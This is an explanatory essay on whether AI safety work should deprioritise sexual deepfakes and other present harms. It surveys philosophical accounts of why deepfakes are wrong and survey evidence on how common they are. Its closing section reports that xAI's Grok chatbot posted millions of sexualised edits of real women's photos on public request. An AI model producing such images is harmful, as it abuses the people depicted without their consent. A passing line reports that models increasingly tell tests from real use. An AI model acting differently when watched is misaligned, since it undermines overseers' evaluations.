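# Deepfake pornography and the debate over whether AI safety work should give consumer harms lower priority

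## The dispute and the terms it uses

Deepfake pornography is sexual imagery of a real, identifiable person, made with AI and without that person's consent. It is one of several harms that AI products already cause, along with biased hiring software and voice-cloning fraud. Some people who work on the risks of advanced AI think that effort spent on these harms takes away from preventing a larger one, a catastrophe caused by much more capable AI systems. Others answer that the existing harms are serious, are happening now, and fall on people whom funders and officials easily overlook.

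Suppose a foundation can pay for one more year of a researcher's time. The researcher could spend it on sexual deepfakes, for example by measuring which safeguards keep image generators from making them. The researcher could also spend it on loss of control, for example by finding out whether an AI system behaves well only when it can tell that someone is testing it. A government institute faces the same choice when it decides which team to enlarge, and so does a researcher choosing a subject.

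People deciding where to spend the next year of work don't need a complete ranking of harms. They need to know where that year would do more good, which depends on how much a year of work can achieve and how many people are already working on each problem. Funders call the second factor neglectedness, meaning how little effort a problem receives relative to its size. Someone could therefore think that sexual deepfakes deserve far more effort in total than they get, and still spend the year on loss of control over AI. The reverse is also possible.

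### Deepfakes, bias and frontier risk

A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording that someone has made or altered with AI to depict a real person. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research synthesis with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, stress that the person appears to say or do something they never said or did. A sexual deepfake, also called "deepfake pornography" or "AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery", shows an identifiable person nude or in a sexual way without their consent. Image-based sexual abuse is a wider term for making, sharing or threatening to share intimate images of someone without consent, whether the images are real or synthetic. It includes, for example, a man posting a genuine nude photograph of his former partner against her will.

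Algorithmic bias occurs when an automated system systematically treats some groups worse than others, for example in hiring, lending or policing. Software that ranks job applications would be biased if it regularly placed older applicants below younger ones with the same qualifications. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a system that learns from past decisions can pick up any prejudice in them.

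Frontier risk is the risk of very large harm from the most capable AI systems, either because people misuse them (for example, to build a biological weapon) or because humans lose control of them. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control", with no clear way to regain it. The systems that count as frontier change over time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by a Chinese-led group of international experts, defines the frontier by capability, without a fixed threshold of size or computing power.

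Existential risk is narrower than catastrophic risk, covering only human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. A cyberattack that closed a country's hospitals for a month would be catastrophic but not existential, because people would recover from it. The World Internet Conference group, like many writers, puts catastrophic and existential risks into one category. This can mislead, because an argument based on the permanence of extinction doesn't necessarily apply to disasters from which people recover.

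An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, alter and run. Bengio and colleagues note that malicious users can get around the safeguards of such models, which makes both sexual deepfakes and other misuse harder to prevent.

### The two communities

AI ethics is the research and advocacy community concerned mainly with present harms, fairness, rights and accountability. A present harm is any harm AI systems are already causing, whoever suffers it. "AI safety" can mean work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI (the narrow sense) or work to prevent any harm from AI (the broad sense). People disagree about which sense should prevail. The AI safety community is the one that formed around the narrow sense.

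Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, treats the difference between the two fields as mostly one of emphasis, since people in both want AI to turn out well for society. The fields differ more in their origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about superintelligent machines as a threat to human survival, and to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide where help does the most good. They trace AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. They say that safety researchers look for badly specified objectives, while ethics researchers look for old inequities that a system has absorbed and spread.

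The two groups don't work together much. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one community. But 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers count as "mixed", because their work matches keywords from both fields.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, asked whether papers engage with the other field's positions. They had a language model score 3,555 papers, checked a subset by hand, and classified 95.4% as "disengagement", which they describe as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension. That description seems too strong for what they measured, because a paper about noisy sensor data falls into the same category when it has no reason to mention ethics.

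Their remaining papers are more telling. About 1.5% of the ethics papers reject the safety field's framing outright, against 0.3% of the safety papers that do the same to ethics. Häggström had the same impression from reading the literature. He found plenty of calls to talk less about extinction and few calls for AI ethicists to step back, beyond the odd snide remark. (He places himself mostly on the safety side, and says so.)

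There are thus two accusations, one of which appears in print more often than the other. The diversion claim is that work on present harms takes resources from work on frontier risk. The distraction claim is that talk of existential risk takes attention from present harms. A person can believe either, both or neither.

The names of the camps are poor guides to what people in them believe. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that concern for future generations is also an ethical position, and that bias in policing is a safety issue for the people it affects. They also object to the labels "near term" and "long term", because discrimination will continue for the foreseeable future and a failure to control AI could do serious damage within a decade. Häggström wants to drop both time labels for much the same reason.

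### Four meanings of "deprioritise"

People who say that deepfake work should have lower priority may be asking for quite different things:

- Less money: fewer grants and salaries for work on sexual deepfakes, or at least none of the next ones.
- Less public attention: fewer headlines, hearings and speeches, with frontier risk in their place.
- A different institution in charge: police, courts or an equality regulator handle the harm, and an AI safety institute doesn't.
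- Exclusion from the term "AI safety": the work goes on, perhaps with more money than before, under another name.

A person can accept one of these without accepting the others. Someone could want a much larger police budget for sexual deepfakes and also want the few people who know how to test frontier models to work only on that testing. That person agrees that a different institution should handle deepfakes but disagrees that the problem should get less money. Another might be happy for newspapers to cover deepfakes as much as they like but object when an AI company counts its nudity filter as progress on catastrophic risk. That objection is about terminology and doesn't depend on how bad the abuse is.

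Britain supplies a real case. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In its press release, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse, with AI-made images of child sexual abuse among its subjects. One present harm went out and another came in on the same day. (Sexual deepfakes of adults went unmentioned.)

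The minister responsible, Peter Kyle, presented the change as a division of labour. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his own department was dealing with bias through its work on AI assurance and a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He added in a written statement to the UK Parliament that the institute's work had never centred on bias. That is somewhat at odds with the institute's stated goal at its launch in 2023, which eWeek recalled as exploring all the risks, including social harms.

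Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of AI, was not reassured. He said it was unclear whether any plan remained to deal with these harms outside the government agency, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. A government can call such a handover a change of institution, but it is a cut if the receiving office has no staff or powers for the job.

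The 2025 edition of Bengio and colleagues' report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. The 2026 edition no longer treats these as separate subjects, so that it can concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It is meant to complement other assessments that consider the broader concerns, including one by a United Nations panel. It still covers sexual deepfakes, under malicious use. Even a single document about AI safety can therefore keep some present harms and leave out others, so an argument for dropping one of them has to give some reason beyond its being a present harm.

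The same distinctions apply when the target is frontier risk. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that extinction by AI should not be a global priority, because governments pass only so many laws a year and money and attention are finite. They want it lower on the public agenda but say plainly that research on existential risk should continue. A frontier-risk researcher could coherently take the same position on deepfakes.

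### Who is the consumer?

In this debate, "consumer harm" loosely means harm from AI products already in use. The term fits some cases. Bengio and colleagues discuss companion chatbots that foster psychological dependence in their users, who are consumers in the ordinary sense.

The term "consumer harm" doesn't suit the two harms that come up most in this dispute. When a teenager uses an app to make a nude picture of a classmate, the teenager is the customer, and the product has done what the customer wanted. The classmate never opened the app or agreed to its terms, and she has no subscription to cancel. Competition between companies won't help her either, since improving the product for the customer makes it worse for her.

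Hiring software is a similar case. Workday, an American company, sells personnel software to employers, and job applicants are suing it over the tools that screen them. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) says the claim concerns people seeking work at other companies. The applicants bought nothing from Workday, which says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company described itself in court as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". If Workday is right, the applicants' complaint is against employers who may not know how the software ranked them.

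The label "consumer harm" also makes the harm sound smaller than it is. It suggests a defective product that can be refunded or recalled, and it encourages confusion with brand safety, which means keeping an AI product from embarrassing its maker. A chatbot that swears at a user is a brand problem. A sexual deepfake may be one too, but the harm to the person depicted matters far more than the maker's embarrassment. "Present harm" is the better term, provided nobody takes it to mean minor harm or to exclude all frontier risks. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, so part of frontier risk is present too.

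### From 2017 to late 2026

According to Prospect's *deepfakes are taking over reality*, the word "deepfakes" first appeared in writing in 2017, as the name of a Reddit user who had put an actor's face on a pornographic video. The journalist Samantha Cole broke the story that December. VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* recounts that by January 2018 enthusiasts had turned the method into an application that people without technical skill could use. Sexual abuse was the technology's first popular use, before political fakes or voice fraud. AI ethics was becoming an organised field at about the same time, and both of its main conferences started in 2018.

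The open dispute began in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Over 30,000 people signed it, but other researchers objected that it left out harms the industry was already causing. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement in which leading scientists said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The journal *Nature* responded with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

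By 2025 the dispute had moved into government, most clearly in the British renaming, and had become more openly political. That September, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. They said they took long-term risks seriously, but objected that longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions, drew outsized resources because it suited Silicon Valley and its political allies.

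Both sides have better evidence now than in 2023, when the case for frontier risk rested heavily on theory and a few isolated incidents with GPT-4. Every leading system of late 2026 far exceeds the limit that the pause letter proposed, and AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. They also report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable. This is evidence about actual systems, which the 2023 signatories had little of, but it does not show that extinction is likely. The World Internet Conference group still considers the conditions that could trigger such a catastrophe insufficiently understood.

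Evidence of present harm has also grown. Researchers have surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries about intimate images made without consent. Early in 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, showed how quickly a mainstream product can produce sexualised pictures of real people. Claims of bias have reached the courts. More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the Workday case, and the company told the judge in November 2026 that the wider classes the applicants want could include millions of people. Workday denies the claims and says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined. A hearing on whether the applicants may sue as a class is due in March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

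## What makes a sexual deepfake wrong

People on both sides of the priority debate agree that sexual deepfakes are wrong, but they agree less about why. The reason matters to a funder because it determines what would count as a remedy. Labeling the image as fake can remedy the wrong if it lies in viewers believing something false, but not if it lies in the woman pictured never having agreed to it.

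There are five main explanations of why a sexual deepfake is wrong. It may deceive the people who see it, damage the reputation of the person shown, violate her consent or sexual privacy, degrade her, or help keep women as a group in a lower position. Most real cases do several of these things at once, so philosophers test which ones matter by using somewhat artificial examples that lack one feature and asking whether the deepfake is still wrong.

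### Deception and the "made with AI" label

Most technical research on deepfakes treats deception as the problem. *Position* (Qiwei, Santo and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, objects that this protects viewers rather than the person depicted. It separates the harm of deceiving viewers from the harm of using someone's likeness without consent, which doesn't depend on fooling anybody. A fake video of Elon Musk recommending an investment harms the viewers who lose their savings, while a sexual deepfake harms the woman it shows even if everybody recognises it as fake. A forged speech by a politician can both mislead voters and damage the politician.

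Their paper also sorts intimate images by two independent questions, whether the image is synthetic and whether the person in it consented. With examples filled in, the table looks like this:

| | Consent | No consent |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | An artist uses AI to make a nude self-portrait | A sexual deepfake |
| Authentic | Pornography that the performers agreed to make | A real intimate photograph that a former partner posts |

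Detection software can tell whether an image was made with AI, but the harm depends on whether the person shown consented. Even a perfect detector would flag the artist's consensual AI self-portrait and pass the former partner's nonconsensual photograph. The table doesn't cover pornography that resembles no real person, which Döring and Le (2026) point out AI can also make, because there is no one whose consent is needed.

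Suppose a boy posts a fake nude picture of a classmate with "made with AI" printed across the corner. Everyone at school knows it is fake, but she still has to sit in a room with people who have looked at it, and he has still used her face without asking. Qiwei and colleagues note that prominent forums for sexual deepfakes already routinely mark them as fake. They also quote Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions and rejected labelling in one sexual deepfake case because "the harms stem from the sharing and viewing of these images".

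Labels could make matters worse. If a platform requires a label instead of removal, an abuser who admits to using AI may escape any penalty. And if a tool certifies a real leaked photograph as authentic, the victim loses the chance to say it is fake. Qiwei and colleagues present these as risks and don't measure how often either happens.

Deception adds to the harm. De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, cites interviews with women who had found themselves in sexual deepfake videos, one of whom worried that "people might actually believe that was me". A label that everyone saw and trusted would relieve that fear, but de Ruiter requires both consent and an announcement that the footage is fake.

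A fake can also hurt someone even if nobody believes it. Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, recall a legend that the American politician Lyndon Johnson wanted to spread a rumour that his opponent had sex with pigs. In the legend, Johnson wanted to make the man deny the rumour, though he didn't expect voters to believe it. Rini and Cohen call this illocutionary harm, which means having to speak publicly about a subject one would rather leave alone. They expect deepfakes to let jilted lovers and bored teenagers do the same to others.

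### Reputation and privacy

Defamation doesn't explain what makes a sexual deepfake wrong, although the damage to reputation can be severe and defamation law is an obvious place to look for a remedy. De Ruiter observes that a sexual deepfake would wrong the woman it shows even if she were the only person ever to see it. Benn (2025) argues in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* that defamation involves depicting someone as depraved or ridiculous. A fake image of a child suffering abuse depicts the child as neither, yet making it plainly wrongs the child.

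Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, imagines a racist society in which people lose standing for talking to someone of another race. A fake video of such a conversation would damage its target's reputation, but most people would blame the racism rather than the video's content. If sexual deepfakes were likewise wrong only because they damage reputations, they would be no worse than other fakes once people stopped thinking less of the women in them. That change in attitudes would be welcome, but many women would presumably still object to the videos.

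The wrong is hard to explain as a loss of privacy because a sexual deepfake doesn't reveal anything. Its maker may have started from a holiday photograph that was already public, and the body in the result belongs to someone else or to nobody. Benn concludes that the intrusion is only simulated. Qiwei and colleagues use the legal scholar Danielle Citron's broader idea of sexual privacy to locate the harm in the subject's undignified presentation and loss of autonomy. This idea covers deepfakes only because it concerns having a say in how one appears rather than keeping secrets. Benn makes the related point that people often give up privacy willingly, and that losing it is a violation only when they haven't agreed.

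### Consent

Benn's own account rests on consent. Agreeing to have sex doesn't amount to agreeing to be recorded. If a host hides a camera in a rented bedroom and films a couple having sex, the host wrongs them because they consented to the sex but not to the recording. A sexual image therefore needs separate consent.

Two things can make an image an image of a particular person. It can look like her, and it can derive from a photograph, which exists only because she was in front of a camera. Benn calls this second link a material connection. Editing can leave both links intact. Victorian studios routinely removed freckles and slimmed waists, and the portraits were still of their sitters. So when someone adds sexual content to an ordinary photograph of a woman, the result is a sexual image of her, and it needs her agreement. Making it without that agreement is wrong, even before anyone shares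 it or suffers from it.

Benn argues that accepting a website's terms hardly counts as consent to any use of one's pictures, because users seldom understand the terms and often can't refuse a service they depend on. In any case, nobody can give blanket consent to sexual images of themselves.

De Ruiter reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point, Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means to our own ends. De Ruiter adds an idea from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that people don't so much have a body as consist of one, and that others know them largely by face and voice. This leads to a right to digital self-representation, which means that nobody may manipulate recordings of someone's face or voice to produce realistic footage that the person would object to. The right doesn't cover everything others might say or show about someone online. Kirkpatrick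 (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, also thinks that accounts based on harm are incomplete, because a deepfake can be wrong without causing any. Kirkpatrick argues that they leave out people's authority over the uses of their own image.

### Consensual pornography and the apple video

Räsänen argues that missing consent can't fully explain what makes a sexual deepfake wrong. In 2024 Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, was seeking €100,000 in damages over deepfake pornography of her. If its makers had instead faked a video of her eating an apple, she wouldn't have consented to that either, but hardly anyone would call it equally bad. Something about sex must therefore account for the difference.

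Many people who condemn sexual deepfakes also accept OnlyFans, a website on which people sell sexual pictures and videos of themselves. A common defence of such work is that sex is no big deal. Räsänen argues that these people can't have it both ways. If sex is no big deal, the fake sex video is no worse than the apple video. If sex is a private expression of love, then selling it to strangers is wrong too. (Räsänen doesn't say which view to drop, only that one of them has to go.)

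The philosopher Fiona Woollard answered an older version of the puzzle, about casual sex and rape, by saying that sexual autonomy matters more than other kinds of autonomy. Räsänen replies that this only brings back the idea that sex is special, and with it the case against OnlyFans.

That reply seems too quick, because "special" is ambiguous. It might mean that sex ought to stay private, or that it matters a great deal who decides. We admire people who give a kidney to a stranger without concluding that kidneys are trivial, and we still think it monstrous to take one from someone. Similarly, someone who thinks control over one's own sexual life is very important can accept videos that people choose to sell and condemn videos that others fake. They do have to give up the slogan that sex is just like eating. Räsänen is right that the slogan can't support both views, and right to ask why control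 over sex should matter so much more than control over one's public image as an apple-eater. Appeals to dignity and to the position of women are partly attempts to answer that question.

### Dignity and the position of women

On a dignity account, a sexual deepfake treats a person as a thing for others to use. Rini and Cohen call this virtual domination. They describe forum users who requested particular actresses in particular sex acts, as if choosing pizza toppings. Rini and Cohen suggest that these users wanted power as well as gratification, since they cared which woman was depicted.

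A face-swapped video also uses the body of a performer, who usually hasn't agreed to this either. ISD's *Nonconsensual AI deepfakes are hurting adult content creators* (2026), a notice about reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, says that AI is making this problem significantly worse. A remedy that covers only the person whose face is used leaves the performer out.

Dignity is difficult to use as a standard, because most people would allow a cruel cartoon of a minister even though it is undignified. Qiwei and colleagues define a dignity harm as the use of someone's likeness in ways they did not consent to. That is clearer, but it raises the problem of the apple video again. Goodyear (2026), in *Dignity and Deepfakes*, turns instead to the right of publicity, which emerged over a century ago when an earlier technology made it easy to capture and spread people's likenesses. Goodyear would build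 on this right to make platforms remove the worst deepfakes.

On the subordination account, a sexual deepfake wrongs women in general as well as the woman in the picture. In *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, Mahr (2026) places sexual deepfakes in a long history of using images against women. Almost all the people shown in these deepfakes are women, which is hard to dismiss as a coincidence. The account also helps explain how a fake sex video differs from the apple video. Where sexual exposure has long been used to shame women and drive them out of public life, a fake sex video can harm a woman in ways the apple video can't.

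The subordination account doesn't fully explain the wrong, however. Räsänen notes that if the wrong were only gender inequality, it would be acceptable to fake pornography of men. Benn, who is largely sympathetic to the feminist arguments, objects that damage to women in general doesn't explain why the particular woman depicted has a complaint. The account is more convincing as a reason why sexual deepfakes are worse than other misuses of a likeness. It also covers a case that an account based on consent can't, since pornography that shows no real person might still degrade women as a group.

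### The pervert's dilemma

In 2020 the philosopher Carl Öhman published a puzzle that tests these accounts in an extreme case. A man makes a sexual deepfake of a woman and keeps it to himself. Öhman stipulates that she can never find out and that nobody can pass the video on. Three claims then look plausible:

1. Making a pornographic deepfake of someone without her consent is wrong.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without her consent is normally permissible.
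3. Under the two stipulations, there is no morally relevant difference between making the deepfake and having the fantasy.

These claims can't all be true. Deception, distress and lost reputation don't distinguish the deepfake from a fantasy, because only its maker sees the video. Neither does effort, since a fantasy can be elaborate and an app may need only one click. Öhman calls this conflict "the pervert's dilemma", and admits having no data on how many people share the feeling that a deepfake kept private is wrong.

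Öhman argues that whether a sexual deepfake is worse than a sexual fantasy depends on how much context one considers. In his view, the deepfake is no worse as an isolated act, but it is part of a practice in which men make pornography of women who never agreed to it. That practice degrades women as a group, he argues, while having sexual fantasies does not. He compares the practice to a heap of sand, which remains a heap when someone removes a grain.

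On this account, the practice is wrong, but the woman in the video would have no more reason to object than any other woman, which is Benn's complaint. Every maker would also have an excuse, because the practice would be just as bad without his particular video.

Other philosophers have looked for a wrong in each individual deepfake. Story and Jenkins (2023) hold that people have a right not to have others tamper with their social identity, and that this right protects their control over their relationships. Distributing a sexual deepfake violates that right, and realistic video makes the violation worse because viewers find it hard to doubt what they seem to see. Story and Jenkins call private making and viewing worrisome but perhaps not wrong in itself, since a man who keeps the video to himself need not intend to change how anyone regards the woman depicted. So they come close to abandoning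 the first claim for Öhman's case. They add that the software probably includes a share button and that such cases are exceedingly rare.

Rini and Cohen's idea of virtual domination suggests a difference between a deepfake and a fantasy. A deepfake exists outside the maker's head, as an image of a real woman that he can make do what he likes. That control can't be the whole difference, because he also controls the people in his daydreams.

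De Ruiter focuses on the manipulation of the woman's recorded face, which a fantasy does not involve. The Kantian part of the argument may well apply here, since the man uses her image for his own ends against her will. The part about social identity applies less well, because it concerns how other people come to know her, and nobody else sees this video.

Benn's account gives the clearest difference between the deepfake and the fantasy, which is that the man made the video from a photograph of her and a thought contains no photograph. Whether a link to a photograph can matter that much morally is debatable. Benn concedes that there is no clear answer in stranger cases, such as pornography that incorporates a handprint somebody left in wet paint.

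In practice, nobody can guarantee that Öhman's stipulations will hold. People lose their phones, and hackers break into accounts. A lawmaker who wants to forbid making sexual deepfakes, as well as sharing them, can therefore cite the risk of exposure without first solving his puzzle.

### Hard cases

A woman finds a sexual deepfake of herself on a colleague's laptop. He has shown it to nobody, and she knows it is fake. It has deceived nobody and has not damaged her reputation, and Story and Jenkins's right against tampering may not apply. Most people would still think she has a serious complaint against him, which accounts based on consent or self-representation easily explain.

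Images without nudity are harder to regulate because many rules depend on nudity. Qiwei and colleagues argue that a picture can be abusive even when its subject is not fully nude. Benn uses the philosopher Michael Rea's definition, under which material is pornography if one can reasonably expect most of its intended audience to use it as pornography. An unaltered photograph of a woman in a bikini is innocent in a holiday album but becomes pornography of her if someone posts it among hard-core videos. By the same reasoning, an AI edit that swaps a politician's suit for a bikini needs her consent if its audience will predictably treat it as sexual, though a nudity filter would miss both this image and the holiday photograph.

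Qiwei and colleagues also count attempts to remove women's hijabs. Many viewers would see nothing sexual in a woman with uncovered hair, so Rea's test might not cover the picture. De Ruiter's right does cover it, because the woman would object to appearing that way. But that right is so broad that it would also protect a vegetarian from a realistic video of herself eating steak, which is a nuisance but not intimate abuse. A narrower rule could protect only what the person herself keeps covered in front of strangers. This would include the hijab case and exclude the steak video, but a moderator can't apply it without knowing something about her.

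The dead can't consent or feel distress. Story and Jenkins think that whether a deepfake of a dead person is wrong depends on how long ago the person died. De Ruiter would ask the next of kin for consent, unless the person left instructions, as the actor Robin Williams did by barring commercial use of his image for 25 years after his death. Asking the next of kin seems reasonable when a museum wants a talking Salvador Dalí to greet its visitors, but it seems wrong for pornography. Benn points out that a relative may consent to surgery on an unconscious patient but not to pornography of her. If the same limit holds after death, only permission that the person gave while alive could authorise a sexual deepfake.

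### What the accounts imply for priority

If sexual deepfakes were wrong only because they deceive viewers, they would need little dedicated work. Companies and researchers already develop detectors, watermarks and records of where an image came from, mostly to fight fraud and political fakes, and the same tools would work against these deepfakes too. A funder could reasonably spend the next year's money elsewhere. Much the same would be true if the wrong were damage to the victim's reputation, since corrections can repair some of that damage and people may learn to distrust video.

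Missing consent is harder to fix, because nothing in an image shows whether the person agreed to it. Someone has to ask her, or believe her when she complains. Qiwei and colleagues want platforms to hide a suspected sexual deepfake while they check for consent, without labelling it publicly. A platform can often reverse a mistaken block, unlike an exposure. They also recommend research on invisible changes to photographs that make them harder for AI tools to edit. They concede that skilled abusers will get past these defences, but hope to stop teenagers and former partners, who mostly lack the skill. Filters inside an image generator help only if its operator wants them to work.

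A year of work on consent is therefore less likely to succeed than a year of work on labels, but consent is more neglected.

On the dignity and subordination accounts, more of the work falls to people other than engineers. A legal duty to remove images requires lawmakers and regulators, and schools, police and employers have at least as large a role as engineers in addressing contempt for women.

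Consent-based accounts also recognize wrongs that are left out of comparisons that only add up suffering. On Benn's view, making the image wrongs the woman even if it never hurts her. Most actual victims do suffer, but they also have a separate claim against whoever made the image, and arguably against a company that sells a tool for making it. The company can meet that claim by withdrawing the tool, without anyone giving up a year of research on loss of control.

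## How many people are harmed, and how badly

Bengio and colleagues write that abuse involving AI-made intimate images is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. People cite several figures for broader claims than those figures support.

### The ten-country survey

The best-known estimate of how many adults sexual deepfakes affect comes from *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024). The polling firm YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults for the study in May and June 2023, in Australia, Mexico, South Korea, the United States and six European countries. Of these, 2.2% reported being victims of "deepfake pornography", meaning that someone had made it of them (1.2%), shared it (1.3%) or threatened to share it (1.2%). Many reported more than one of these.

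The ten countries have somewhat over 550 million adults, so 2.2% would be about 12 million people, though the true number could be much higher or lower.

The estimate is probably too low, for several reasons. The researchers first asked whether anyone had digitally altered an image to show the respondent nude or in a sexual way. They then asked only those who said yes whether the material included a video and whether that video was a deepfake. The estimate therefore leaves out still pictures, which are what "nudify" apps typically make. It also counts people who weren't sure as a no and covers only events since the respondent turned 18. Finally, respondents couldn't report deepfakes they had never found out about.

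The figure could also be too high, because online surveys are bad at counting rare events. If 1% of respondents carelessly said yes, they would account for nearly half of the 2.2%. The series of questions and YouGov's quality checks reduce this problem but probably don't remove it.

The wording of the question affects the figure even more. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) used the same survey but reported the first question by itself, to which 8.0% said yes. That figure includes still images and pictures made with ordinary photo-editing software. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) cites an older survey by Flynn and colleagues, in which 14.1% of respondents had experienced the making, sharing or threatened sharing of deepfake or otherwise altered images. That survey dates from about 2019, so AI can't have produced most of those images.

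Survey estimates of the share of people harmed range from 1% to 14%, depending on the question asked. All of these surveys predate the cheap, realistic image editing of 2025 and 2026. Umbach and her colleagues expected the rates to rise.

Men were about twice as likely as women to say that someone had made a deepfake of them (1.6% against 0.7%), although almost everyone shown on deepfake websites is a woman. Umbach and colleagues suggest that extortionists often target men and can threaten them with an image without publishing it, and that the actors and musicians who fill the websites rarely answer YouGov surveys. If so, the websites and the survey reflect partly different crimes.

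### Distress, withdrawal and extortion

Most of the evidence on severity concerns image-based sexual abuse in general, which includes real photographs as well as fakes. In the ten-country survey, 3,189 people reported at least one kind of this abuse and answered questions about their most significant experience. Umbach, Henry and Beard found that 61.4% of them reported at least one harm and 33.4% reported damage to their mental health. Women were 1.7 times as likely as men to report that damage, and twice as likely to say that the perpetrator had abused them in other ways. Almost half of the perpetrators were current or former partners.

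Some respondents, more often men, said they were fine with what had happened or found it funny. Of the 274 people who chose "other" and described the effect in their own words, 74% reported no impact, and several explained that the images had never been shared. Of all victims, 30.9% had neither told anyone nor reported what happened.

These figures can't show how much of the damage the images caused, because a woman whose partner abuses her in several ways may be depressed for several reasons, and the survey has no comparison group. It also recorded whether people felt a harm but not how long it lasted. Interviews provide more detail about the worst cases. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites a study by McGlynn and colleagues in which 75 people described isolation, a break in their social lives and a sense that their existence was under threat. Interviewees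 usually come forward because something bad happened to them, so such studies can't show how often the worst cases occur.

The public thinks deepfakes are slightly less bad than real intimate images. Umbach and colleagues asked people to rate acts on a scale from −2 ("definitely should not be a crime") to 2 ("definitely should be"). On average, people rated sharing a real intimate image 0.27 points higher than sharing a deepfake of an ordinary person, and secretly filming someone 0.56 points higher than making a deepfake. But these ratings measure opinions about punishment, not harm, and most respondents knew little about deepfakes.

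The evidence on withdrawal from work and public life is weaker. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) summarises research in which victims retreat from online spaces for fear of harassment, and other studies report harm to careers. Some people are clearly affected, but these works do not estimate how many leave a job or decide against standing for office. Exposure is easier to count. In 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, found tens of thousands of sexual deepfakes of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women. Fear can also affect women who have not been depicted. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites a representative survey of 1,403 British adults in which women were significantly more likely than men to fear becoming a target.

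Extortion is common, though in 2023 most of it didn't need AI. *Sextortion* (Henry, 2024) reports that 14.5% of adults in the same ten-country survey had received a threat to release intimate images of them, about twelve times the share who had received such a threat involving a deepfake video. AI could change this ratio, because an extortionist no longer needs a real intimate image of the victim.

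Surveys of adults don't measure harm to children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery, assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos in 2025 as showing realistic child sexual abuse. IWF (2026) reports that 3,443 of these were videos, up from 13 the year before, and that 65% of the videos were in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43% of non-AI videos. AI material is still a small part of the reports the charity receives. The counts include only files that analysts found, so they depend on how hard the analysts looked, and they don't show how many children were harmed.

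### Grok, December 2025 to March 2026

xAI owns both the chatbot Grok and the social network X, where Grok has a public account. A user can reply to someone else's post, mention Grok and ask it to change the photograph in the post. At the end of 2025, Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread, where the woman in it and everyone she knew could see it. This took a single public request. Fontana and colleagues point out that an abuser previously had to find a tool, upload a photograph, make the image in private and publish it somewhere else.

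Requests for Grok to undress women in images had been increasing through December. X launched one-click image editing on 29 December, and two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The women targeted included celebrities and ordinary users. One of them wrote under a picture of herself that she had not given permission and wanted it deleted immediately.

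Three groups tried to estimate how many of Grok's images were sexual. Conger and colleagues, reporting for the *New York Times*, ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

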